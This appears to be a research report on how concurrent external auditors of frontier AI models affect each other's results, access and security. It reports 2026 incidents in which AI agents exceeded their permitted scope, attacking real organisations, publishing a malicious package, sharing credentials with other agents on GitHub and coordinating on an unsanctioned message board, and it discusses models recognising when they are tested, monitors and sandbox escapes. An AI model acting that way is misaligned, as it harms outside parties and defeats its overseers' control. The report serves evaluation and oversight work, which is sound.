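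In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of a sentence, "The truth is the", and sets three neurons in one layer to the value 10. The model completes the sentence with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The server applies this change only while it runs that researcher's request, and the original model stays unchanged. Researchers can't access the shared weights directly, so they edit a copy of the parameters instead. NDIF admits only people whom the model's provider has authorised.

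The alternative is to give each researcher a separate copy of the model. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon did this because researchers could run any code inside the model, and one person's code could have interfered with another's. Separate copies require a lot of hardware. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte of memory, so its weights alone would fill 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Three auditors with their own copies would need 39. Loading a large model also takes time, but NDIF's users don't have to wait because the model is already loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that working remotely was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

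NDIF doesn't host closed models such as GPT or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer the same kind of access without giving up their weights, and AL3 auditors would benefit a great deal if they did. NDIF keeps interventions separate, but its published benchmarks measure speed and don't show whether a busy server changes the rounding in another user's experiment. The same question applies to *vLLM-Lens*, a newer tool for studying very large open models, which supports batches whose size changes with demand.

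### Keeping results comparable

A fixed snapshot deals with the largest changes. The developer would keep the auditors' versions of the model, safeguards and system prompt available for the whole window and give each an identifier. B would still need a second configuration for testing repairs. If the developer had to replace the fixed version urgently, the auditors would at least need to know exactly when it happened.

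Reserved hardware would protect auditors from each other's load, at the cost just described. A cheaper option is to reserve a minimum speed, such as 40 tokens a second for each of A's running tasks. A's 120,000 tokens would then take 50 minutes, leaving ten minutes for the tools to run. The developer could also use batch-invariant software only for tests that need exact repetition, and faster software for everything else.

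Where auditors have to share, the developer could record the queue time, speed, batch size and model version for each answer and return them with it. This takes little effort and would let A see whether its failures came at busy times. A could also repeat a few control tasks throughout the window. If the same tasks took 35 minutes on Monday and 55 on Thursday, A would know that something had changed before it looked at any scores. Controls are much better at detecting slow service than small changes in ability, since 100 tasks with an 80% success rate have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

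A delay can count as a failed task in one harness and a pause in another, so auditors have to report how theirs works. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to describe the harness, tools, safeguards and reasoning setting, and to report the number of attempts and retries, the tokens used, the cost and the elapsed time. It also asks them to say whether they are estimating the model's best performance, comparing several models or testing the safeguards. A comparison should keep the harness and budget fixed or use the same standard set of harnesses, while an estimate of best performance should use the strongest harness that a capable user might reasonably have. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier steps to keep the important information available.

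OpenAI's list doesn't include the load on the model service or the times at which the tests ran, though both would be easy to add. OpenAI cites METR as a good example of how to handle a change in test software. When METR moved its time-horizon tests to a new software framework, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up, so that differences between frameworks wouldn't be mistaken for differences between models.

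Most of these measures need the developer's cooperation, because only the developer can keep a model version unchanged or see the load on its servers. But auditors who had the same load records and notice of changes could do their own scheduling reasonably well.

### A direct experiment on concurrent auditors

None of the studies above compares one auditor's results with and without another auditor on the same service. Thinking Machines Lab studied batch size but not test scores. Anthropic changed the sandbox's resources but not the traffic on the model. Bjarnason and colleagues repeated runs without separating the causes of the variation. A developer may have made the comparison privately.

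The experiment would be fairly easy to design. A would run the same tasks on a fixed snapshot under three conditions, switching between them every few hours in random order so that the time of day didn't favour any of them.

| Condition | Other traffic | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | None | A's normal score and variation |
| A with filler | Ordinary requests, matched to B's in number and length | The effect of load |
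| A with B | B's actual attacks | Any further effect of what B's prompts contain |

A shouldn't know which condition is running. A's harness would record the speed, errors and full answers, and A would score each run twice, once with a 60-minute limit and once with a token limit. If the difference disappeared under the token limit, slow service would probably be the cause. If B's attacks had a larger effect than the filler, one possible explanation would be competition for experts, which the researchers could check by repeating the experiment on a model without experts.

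Sample size is the main difficulty. A would need about 2,900 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 77% at the usual 5% significance level. At 40 minutes each, those runs would take more than 1,900 hours of model time per condition. Harnesses normally run tasks concurrently, as Anthropic describes in its guide to evaluations, but if A ran 50 at once, it would itself put a heavy load on the service. Shorter tasks would make the experiment practical, and comparing the same tasks across conditions would reduce the number of runs needed.

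It would be easiest to start with an open-weight model. A few institutes could rent the hardware, act as A, B and C, and control the load without asking a developer for permission. Their results would not apply exactly to a closed service with different software, but they would show which effects are large enough to look for there.

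## Can material from one test leak into another?

Contamination happens when material from one test reaches another. Heavy traffic is a separate problem, because it can change an auditor's score without any material passing between tests. Agents in different tests may visit the same public website, and auditors caught agents using this route in the summer of 2026. The developer may also keep the questions that an auditor sends it, or an auditor's published results may end up in a later model's training data.

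### Contact between runs in UK AISI's July test

In July 2026, UK AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to break into. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access on so agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

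Some of these actions affected other runs. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left behind accounts and files with instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that a Mythos 5 agent had leaked its own login details so that others could find them.

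The material even crossed from one company's model to another's. According to OpenAI, Sol reused a GitHub token, which works much like a password, that another laboratory's agent had left in public. That agent was almost certainly Mythos 5, since UK AISI attributed every unsanctioned action to either Sol or Mythos 5.

The agents shared material through a public website, so isolating UK AISI's own systems did not prevent the sharing. None of the agents tried to break out of their sandboxes. All of the runs belonged to one auditor, but if auditors A and B had given agents the same challenge that week, with the same internet access, B's agents could have found material that A's agents had left on the site.

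Agents at OpenAI communicated on a far larger scale that month, during the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI disclosed that the models also took test solutions directly from Hugging Face's systems. An auditor that stores confidential answers with an outside host therefore has to treat that host as part of the test environment.

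### Are the runs still independent?

Auditors usually treat each run as a separate sample of what the model can do, which lets them calculate a margin of error from the number of runs. If runs share material, they tend to succeed or fail together, and each one adds less information. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each connected group and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose an auditor makes 40 runs, which fall into ten groups of four with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 2.5, so the 40 runs are worth only 16 independent ones. If 30% of them succeed, the standard error is 11.5 percentage points instead of 7.2.

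The correction fixes the margin of error but not the score, which no longer measures what one agent can do alone. Suppose a model solves a challenge 10% of the time without help, and the first success leaves behind something that lets every later run succeed. The expected success rate is 41% if the auditor makes ten runs one after another, and 78% with 40 runs. This is an extreme case, but it shows that adding runs, the usual way to reduce noise, can inflate the score further.

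UK AISI's summary doesn't estimate how the contact affected its scores. At least one of Sol's two attempts to find a way into the range failed, and 112 of the 122 runs contained no unsanctioned action, so most of the sample is probably sound. But UK AISI might not count reading a public hint as unsanctioned, so more than 10 runs may have been affected. Sol had something to find only because UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 at the same time, which also slightly compromises any comparison between the two models.

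The obvious remedy is to isolate the runs. UK AISI is adding fine-grained network controls and real-time monitoring that can block actions to its cyber ranges, and will now grant internet access only when there is a positive reason to. But isolation makes tests less realistic, and agents that can't fetch ordinary tools may look weaker than they are. An auditor can provide a local copy of the tools, but someone has to maintain it, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that gave them access to little more than such a copy.

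Isolation can also fail without the model doing anything clever. Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of its test environments had unintended internet access, although it had told the models they were offline. OpenAI reported that one model attacked a real website whose name happened to match that of the fictional target. Irregular had related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same environment, so one faulty set-up affected tests for several developers. Trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox before each batch of runs would catch this kind of fault with almost no effort.

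### Test questions in the developer's hands

When auditor C sends an unpublished biology question to the model service, the developer receives it in readable form. The developer may log the question for security reasons, study it, or train on it, deliberately or by accident. Any later auditor who asks the same question may then be measuring the model's memory of it, and C cannot warn them because C doesn't know what the developer did with the question.

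Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as a conflict between two legitimate needs for secrecy. A model owner M has a private set of information, P_M, that it wants to keep from the evaluator. The evaluator E has a private set, P_E, that it wants to keep from the owner. Each may also need something from the other. If R_E is what the evaluator needs to know and R_M is what the owner needs to know, there is a mutual privacy problem when

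P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need details of the weights, training data or safeguards. The developer needs to know that C is staying within the agreed limits. It has no real need to read C's questions, but the easiest way to check is to watch C's requests, which contain them. The summer's incidents have made the need to check stronger. OpenAI included monitoring and stop conditions in its review of outside testing.

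An auditor may have to protect its methods as well as its questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem with Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and made the cars run differently on the road. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

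Most auditors have to rely on a no-retention promise, such as the one OpenAI gave some of GPT-5's testers. Bucknall and colleagues doubted that an auditor could verify such a promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, seem to have shared this doubt. They tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private one away from commercial services.

No-retention terms also leave the developer without the logs it needs to investigate misuse of a reduced-safeguard variant or help an auditor work out why a run failed. They would be unsuitable for auditor B, which wants the developer to keep B's successful attacks and fix the weaknesses. Retention terms therefore have to differ between auditors, even on the same endpoint.

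There is decent evidence that test material often gets into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that contamination inflated scores more in larger models. These findings concern benchmarks in general and don't show that any developer has trained on questions an auditor sent in confidence.

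A shared prompt cache could also let one auditor learn something about another's test without the developer's involvement. The model responds sooner when a request opens with text already in the cache, so someone who sends a guess and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that another user recently sent the same text. The auditor has to guess the text first, and other traffic makes the timing less reliable, so a long unpublished question is probably at little risk. Detecting that somebody is running a particular public benchmark would be easier. The developer can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each account. The server then repeats some work when two accounts send the same opening, but auditors with different tests would seldom do so.

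### A test that neither side can read

Bucknall and colleagues considered several ways to protect both sides. A neutral intermediary could see the model and the questions and tell each party only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both parties would have to trust the intermediary. *TRUCE* (2024) notes that secret benchmarks also have a problem with quality control, because somebody still has to check that the questions are good.

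Cryptography can reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets one party prove a statement about some data without revealing the data. But the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protected the developer's model and let the developer see the whole audit. The researchers knew of no way for a developer to prove to an evaluator that it had kept no log of the evaluator's requests.

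Hardware protections have made more progress. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the company running the machine shouldn't be able to read what is inside. UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tried this with biology questions that stayed hidden from Anthropic. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in place. But the trial was very small. Trask and colleagues report that it used GPT-2, a model already years out of date, and five rows of test data.

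Their own pilot, whose participants included Google and OpenMined, was much closer to a real evaluation. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. One party rents the enclave, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software running in it.
2. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.
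4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of it, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The code runs once both parties have approved it. The enclave then releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Staff from the evaluation institute AVERI judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own private questions. Trask and colleagues report no safety scores, so their results concern only the method.

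The guarantee was weaker than "double-blind" suggests. The evaluator couldn't inspect all of Google's code, because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work, and AVERI accepted this. An enclave also protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, and the evaluator relied on Google's services to sign and verify the enclave's fingerprint. This was still better than sending the questions through an ordinary endpoint, but AVERI had to trust Google not to access them.

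Encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle, which would be a serious problem for an auditor with only two weeks of access. The pilot also used a single processor, whereas the largest models need many. The method suits C's list of questions far better than A's long software tasks, which need tools and constant exchanges with a sandbox. It would also be hard to use with a reduced-safeguard variant, because the developer couldn't check the requests for misuse.

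### Models that recognise a test

Auditors spread some test material themselves by publishing it. Task descriptions, transcripts and commentary become part of the web text that developers train new models on. A later model might learn the answers, or it might learn to recognize tests and behave better during them.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's figures on this second possibility. After the July incident, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often eight models attacked people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

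Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't determine whether this apparent rapid improvement meant that the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave alignment testing as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time.

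Some models also suspected that the results of their actions were made up. GPT-6 Astra stated this in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the others in less than 10%. Another model was in fact writing the results. This suspicion may bias a test in the opposite direction. A model that thinks its victims are fictional may attack more readily than it would in real life, whereas one that thinks someone is checking its alignment may hold back.

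Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said the setting is simulated. That seems right, because in July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Good behaviour is harder to interpret if the model has recognised the test.

These figures measure how often models recognise tests, not how they learned to. A capable model might notice that a tool's reply is implausible without having read about an evaluation, and Astra's suspicions look more like inference of this kind than memory. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that models recognise tests, but only weak evidence that they learned to from published ones.

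Earlier runs can leave traces on the web too. The material agents left on GitHub in July helped other agents within days. UK AISI and GitHub removed it, but they could not be certain they had removed every copy, and descriptions of the episode will remain online. How often later runs find such material is unknown. UK AISI was auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

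Auditors can respond by holding back some test items for later use, as MLCommons did with its reserve set. But each item loses some of its value the first time an auditor sends it through an ordinary endpoint, so the auditor has to keep writing new ones. Secrecy also makes the test harder for outsiders to criticise, and it can make the test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised, after an early audit by METR, that they could have helped the auditor find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach.

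Delaying publication helps only until a developer next collects training data after the release. It would also have been a bad idea in July, when other testers needed to know quickly that their agents might misuse open internet access. A better compromise is to publish the findings and numbers immediately and restrict the transcripts. UK AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the full transcripts of the July incident and gave a larger group redacted versions. Their aim was to protect sensitive information, but the same arrangement would help keep test material out of training data.

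### How much contamination would change a verdict?

The harm from a leak depends on the test. If a model has memorised the answers to C's biology questions, it looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add safeguards it doesn't need. If the model has learned to recognise an alignment test, or the developer has trained it against B's exact attacks, it looks safer than it is, which is worse for the public.

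For a question set, C can compare old items with new ones. Suppose a score of 80% triggers a warning, and the model gets 84% on 300 questions that C has used before but 74% on 100 new ones. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so it is probably more than chance. But the 95% confidence interval for the new score runs from about 65% to 83%, which includes the 80% threshold. With 400 new questions and the same score, the interval would run from about 70% to 78%, and C could conclude that contamination had pushed the score over the threshold. C would also have to show that the new questions weren't harder, for example by giving both sets to an older model that couldn't have seen either.

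Testing for contact between agents requires a different comparison. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the supposed cause. Agents built on five current models made the same mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, when the supposed cause was present, and in no more than 1% when it was absent. An auditor could use the same design by giving one group of isolated runs a copy of what earlier agents had left behind and giving a second group nothing. If only the first group's success rate crossed a danger threshold, the contact would have been enough to change the verdict.

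Evaluation awareness is the hardest to test. UK AISI could try new scenarios realistic enough that Opus 5.5 seldom suspects a test. The improvement over Mythos 5 would look genuine if the model still attacked nobody, but the original result would have been badly misleading if it attacked often. Neither outcome would show that publishing evaluations caused the awareness. To show that, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with published evaluations in its data and one without, and compare how often they recognise a new test. Researchers could start more cheaply by further training two copies of an open-weight model with the same difference in data.

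## Can one auditor's work or accident cost the others their access?

An auditor can lose access because other auditors have used up the shared capacity, or because the developer stops everyone after an accident in one auditor's test. There was a clear public example of the second in the summer of 2026. Shortages of capacity are harder to document. Apollo had high throughput with Astra on only two of its three days, which suggests that OpenAI was rationing capacity, but the rest may have gone to OpenAI's own work rather than to other auditors. The effects of a shortage are still easy to calculate, and they depend heavily on how the developer divides its capacity.

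### Dividing five days of capacity

Tokens measure load better than requests do, because one step of a long software task can use far more tokens than a biology question. Suppose the service in the invented case can process 240 million tokens a day for outside auditors, or 1,200 million over the five days that A, B and C have it. A wants 1,200 million for its software tasks, B 600 million for its attacks and C 200 million for its biology tests, a total of 2,000 million.

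| Rule | A gets (millions) | B gets (millions) | C gets (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with A first | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional shares | 720 | 360 | 120 |
| Equal shares, reusing what is left over | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Smallest test first | 400 | 600 | 200 |

If nobody makes a rule, access is first come, first served. If auditor A queues all its tasks a few minutes before the others start, B and C get no access.

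Under proportional shares, each auditor gets 60% of its request, which rewards exaggeration. If C asked for 600 million tokens instead of 200 million, the requests would add up to 2,400 million and each auditor would get half of its request. C would have 300 million, more than it needs, and A and B would get less than before.

Under equal sharing, the developer first offers each auditor 400 million. C needs only 200 million, so A and B split the other 200 million and get 500 million each. C gains nothing by exaggerating, since it already gets all it can use. But B would gain by registering as two organisations that want 300 million each. Both would get their full request, and A would drop to 400 million. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as one auditor before it can share equally.

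The best rule depends on whether an unfinished test is still useful. If C asks a random 60% of its questions, its margin of error grows by about 29% (1/√0.6), which is tolerable. But suppose C plans to spend 150 million tokens on training the model further, to bring out dormant abilities, and then 50 million on questions. With its proportional share of 120 million, C couldn't finish the training and would have no result. Equal sharing suits this case because C can finish its test, while A and B can still run shorter versions of theirs.

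If unfinished tests are worthless, equal sharing completes only C's test and wastes the other 1,000 million tokens. Serving the smallest test first completes both C's and B's. But A would then come last at every release, and long tasks like A's are the ones that show how much a model can do alone.

A better solution is to ask each auditor in advance for the smallest version of its test that would still be useful. If A plans 12 attempts at each task, and each round of attempts takes 100 million tokens, cutting the plan to four would bring A's use down to 400 million, and everything would fit exactly. In the International Network's hacking exercise, uncertainty levelled off after about five attempts, so A's results would probably be somewhat less precise but still useful.

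Unused capacity also expires. If the auditors spend Monday repairing their set-ups and use only 40 million tokens, they can't use the other 200 million on Friday, so at least one auditor needs a test ready on the first morning.

### The developer's staff

A developer can rent more processors faster than it can train another engineer to understand its monitoring system. Embedded assessments depend especially on such people. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms that OpenAI offered in November to Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. Assessors can get checkpoints, code and data, and can also talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Apollo alone is sending six people for four months. It can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests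 to it, so some findings will take up staff time twice.

Waiting times rise faster than the number of auditors. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula for the average wait is

wait = u / (1 − u) × average time per request

where u is the share of the engineer's time that requests take up. Suppose each auditor needs a quarter of one engineer's week and a typical request takes two hours. With two auditors, u is 0.5 and the average wait is two hours. With three it is six hours, which is most of a working day. A fourth auditor would fill the engineer's week, and the queue would keep growing. None of this would show up in a record of quotas, even though an auditor who waits a day for a working key has lost the same day as one whose requests the server refuses.

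### An open connection at one partner

The shared halt to evaluations in 2026 began with a test environment belonging to Irregular. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated environment prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, saw signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day.

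Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six involved Irregular's environment. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
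- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry for code in the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

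Anthropic shares responsibility for this accident with Irregular. It acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections before the tests and watched the logs during them. Neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

The consequences spread beyond the two companies. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and had since resumed them. By then, UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5 had also become public. Anthropic applied the pause by type of test, so any partner running or about to start a cyber evaluation of these models would have had to wait, whatever the state of its own systems. This is the clearest documented case of blocking, but its scale is unknown because Anthropic did not name the affected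 partners or the tests they had planned.

The length of the pause is also uncertain. Dey reported for Reuters that the outside evaluations were paused for "several weeks", but Anthropic had used that phrase about some of its training environments. If outside tests stopped on 23 July with the rest, the pause lasted at most 39 days. Anthropic paused its internal cyber evaluations only "briefly", so it could probably test its own models for part of the time when outsiders couldn't.

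Stopping everyone was probably reasonable at first. Anthropic had found that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and it couldn't know on 23 July which other partners had made a similar mistake. UK AISI's runs then turned out to have a problem of their own, which suspending only Irregular would not have addressed. The case for a general pause weakened over time, because Anthropic could have checked partners one by one and let the safe ones return. It has not said whether it did this.

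### The conditions for coming back

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They apply in full to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default and connects only to the model service. The partner keeps the account keys outside it and verifies the set-up before every evaluation.
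- Before the real runs, the partner has the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close human supervision. The partner also confirms that each challenge is solvable, because agents tend to look for other routes when a target is offline.
- Every prompt sets out the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, worded as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is still a usable rule if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" is then false.
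- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

A partner that needs internet access has to work out with Anthropic whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

These conditions are sensible, and two of them address faults that contributed directly to the July incidents, but they also use up some of the access they protect. An escape test that takes one day leaves four days of a five-day window. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added 20% to the inference (the running of the model) that it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If auditors' monitors had the same overhead and ran on the shared endpoint, the 1,200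 million tokens in the example would support only 1,000 million tokens of testing, a reduction as large as C's whole test.

The monitoring rule may also require better access. An auditor that sees only final answers can't follow the model's reasoning, so Anthropic has to provide that reasoning or accept a weaker monitor.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work more than once that summer and autumn. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, links the company's changes to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that Astra might be exceptionally dangerous at hacking. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused frontier-model work in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then opened a more limited route for running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. It gave safety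 and alignment work priority in the move to secured environments.

These measures concerned OpenAI's own clusters. The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Auditor A's software tasks would fit that description. It is not publicly known whether the pause applied to outside auditors or whether any of them lost access. OpenAI attributed the pause to an agent in its own training, so any interruption would have been caused by OpenAI, not by another auditor.

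### Does every new auditor add to the security risk?

Developers can argue for a short list of auditors because each one adds another way for something to go wrong. The most detailed public analysis of these risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project.

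They identified seven categories of risk and rated them for different types of access, such as sending queries, reading the model's internals or changing them. They did not rate them by the number of auditors, so the last column below is inferred from their categories.

| Risk | What happens | What one more auditor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Credential compromise | An attacker obtains an auditor's login | Another set of accounts to steal |
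| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period and an attacker uses it | Another set of accounts to close |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaks sensitive material by mistake | More people and computers that hold such material |
| Model theft | An attacker copies the weights, or trains a copy on the model's answers | A lot if the auditor can read the weights, otherwise much less |
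| Capability reconstruction | An attacker learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Depends on the documents and data the auditor receives |
| Model manipulation | An attacker alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor | Little or nothing unless the auditor can change the model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An attacker gets past the safeguards | Another holder of working attacks, if the auditor looks for them |

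Each additional auditor increases the risk, but the amount varies greatly with the type of access. Hurel and colleagues considered write access to a model's internals the most dangerous type, and queries and evaluation data among the least. Nobody has published real probabilities, but suppose an auditor with deep access has a 5% chance of a breach during a window, and one that only sends queries has a 0.5% chance. Five query-only auditors would together have about a 2.5% chance of at least one breach, half that of the single auditor with deep access. Limiting the number of auditors is therefore an imprecise way to reduce risk if the few who remain have the deepest access.

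The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent, but they may not be, because auditors who rent the same sandbox share its faults. A developer may therefore judge the risk of a breach better by counting separate environments than by counting auditors.

The evidence behind the ratings is thin. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and many of their examples come from outside auditing. One of the closest is the leak of LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and that soon appeared in full on a file-sharing network. The analysis also focuses on human attackers and human error and mostly leaves aside models that misbehave on their own. Two months after the analysis came out, Anthropic's outside evaluations were stopped by accidents in which models attacked strangers through an open connection. That danger depends much more on how many agent runs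 an auditor makes, and with what tools, than on the number of auditors, and C's questions add almost nothing to it.

Most of the proposed controls are ordinary security practice, including accounts that expire automatically, hardware keys, limited permissions and checks when an auditor leaves. With these controls, protecting an extra auditor with query access would be fairly cheap. For deeper access, Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible at the time. The embedded assessments of late 2026 suggest that it has become more practical, though they require more staff.

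### Trading access against queries

If a shared endpoint is full, a developer might give an auditor deeper access to the model instead of more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho offer a way to measure this exchange in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). Their three resources are model access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the auditor's own analysis program, not the developer's serving capacity). Data is therefore the closest match to a quota.

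A researcher chooses something an auditor wants to find out, such as whether a model's reply is a lie, and trains a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the answer from whatever the auditor can see. The researcher repeats this for many combinations of the three resources and records the best score for each. Combinations with the same score form a level curve. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many, the auditor can trade one for the other. If extra queries never raise the score, they can't substitute for access.

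Goyal and colleagues tried this on three tasks. They scored two of them by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest reply as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02–0.10, but deeper access by only 0.01–0.03. More queries also helped. |
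| Detect a developer that passes off the model's response to another input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | With the model's bare predictions the score stayed at about 0.5, whatever the data or compute. Access to internals raised it. |
| Detect lies | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and each further layer 0.01 or less. |

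An auditor can measure the gap between two groups from the model's outputs alone, because the gap is a difference between averages of those outputs. A developer that swaps responses, however, can choose one that looks plausible, and the auditor has to look inside the model to notice that the response doesn't fit the question.

The lie-detection results are the most relevant to a crowded endpoint. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.90 with no hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, thirty times as many. This gives some empirical support to Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that deeper access can partly make up for a short window. The best result, 0.98, needed both the hidden layer and the 3,000 transcripts.

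However, this trade-off between access and data doesn't hold reliably. With Mistral's model, unlike the others, enough extra data could make up for the missing layers. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access or data sometimes lowered the score on these new kinds of lies, possibly because the probes had learned details of one kind. None of the tasks resembles A's long software projects, and no experiment had several auditors competing for the same model.

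Sharing activations also carries a security risk. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to internals as a high risk for model theft, but they put activations and weights in the same category. One layer's activations reveal much less than a copy of the weights, so sharing them may be safer than the rating implies. A developer that wants to relieve a busy endpoint could try this first with tests like C's, where the questions are short and the auditor can run the analysis on its own machines.

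### Keeping one auditor's trouble from spreading

Reserved quotas are the simplest protection against scarcity. In the example, the developer could guarantee each auditor 40 million tokens a day and divide the remaining 120 million according to demand. C would then finish its 200 million tokens in five days even if A and B used all the shared tokens. To avoid waste, the developer could release to the others any part of a reserve that an auditor gives up in the morning. C would still need some priority after an outage, since one lost day would leave it 40 million tokens short.

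The developer can suspend one auditor without stopping the others if it has already given each of them different keys, sandboxes and permissions. Suppose A's agent escapes. If the developer stops everybody for two days, 720 million tokens remain, and equal sharing would give C its 200 million and A and B 260 million each. If the developer stops only A, B and C can use the 480 million tokens available on those two days. Both could finish, with 400 million left for A when it returns.

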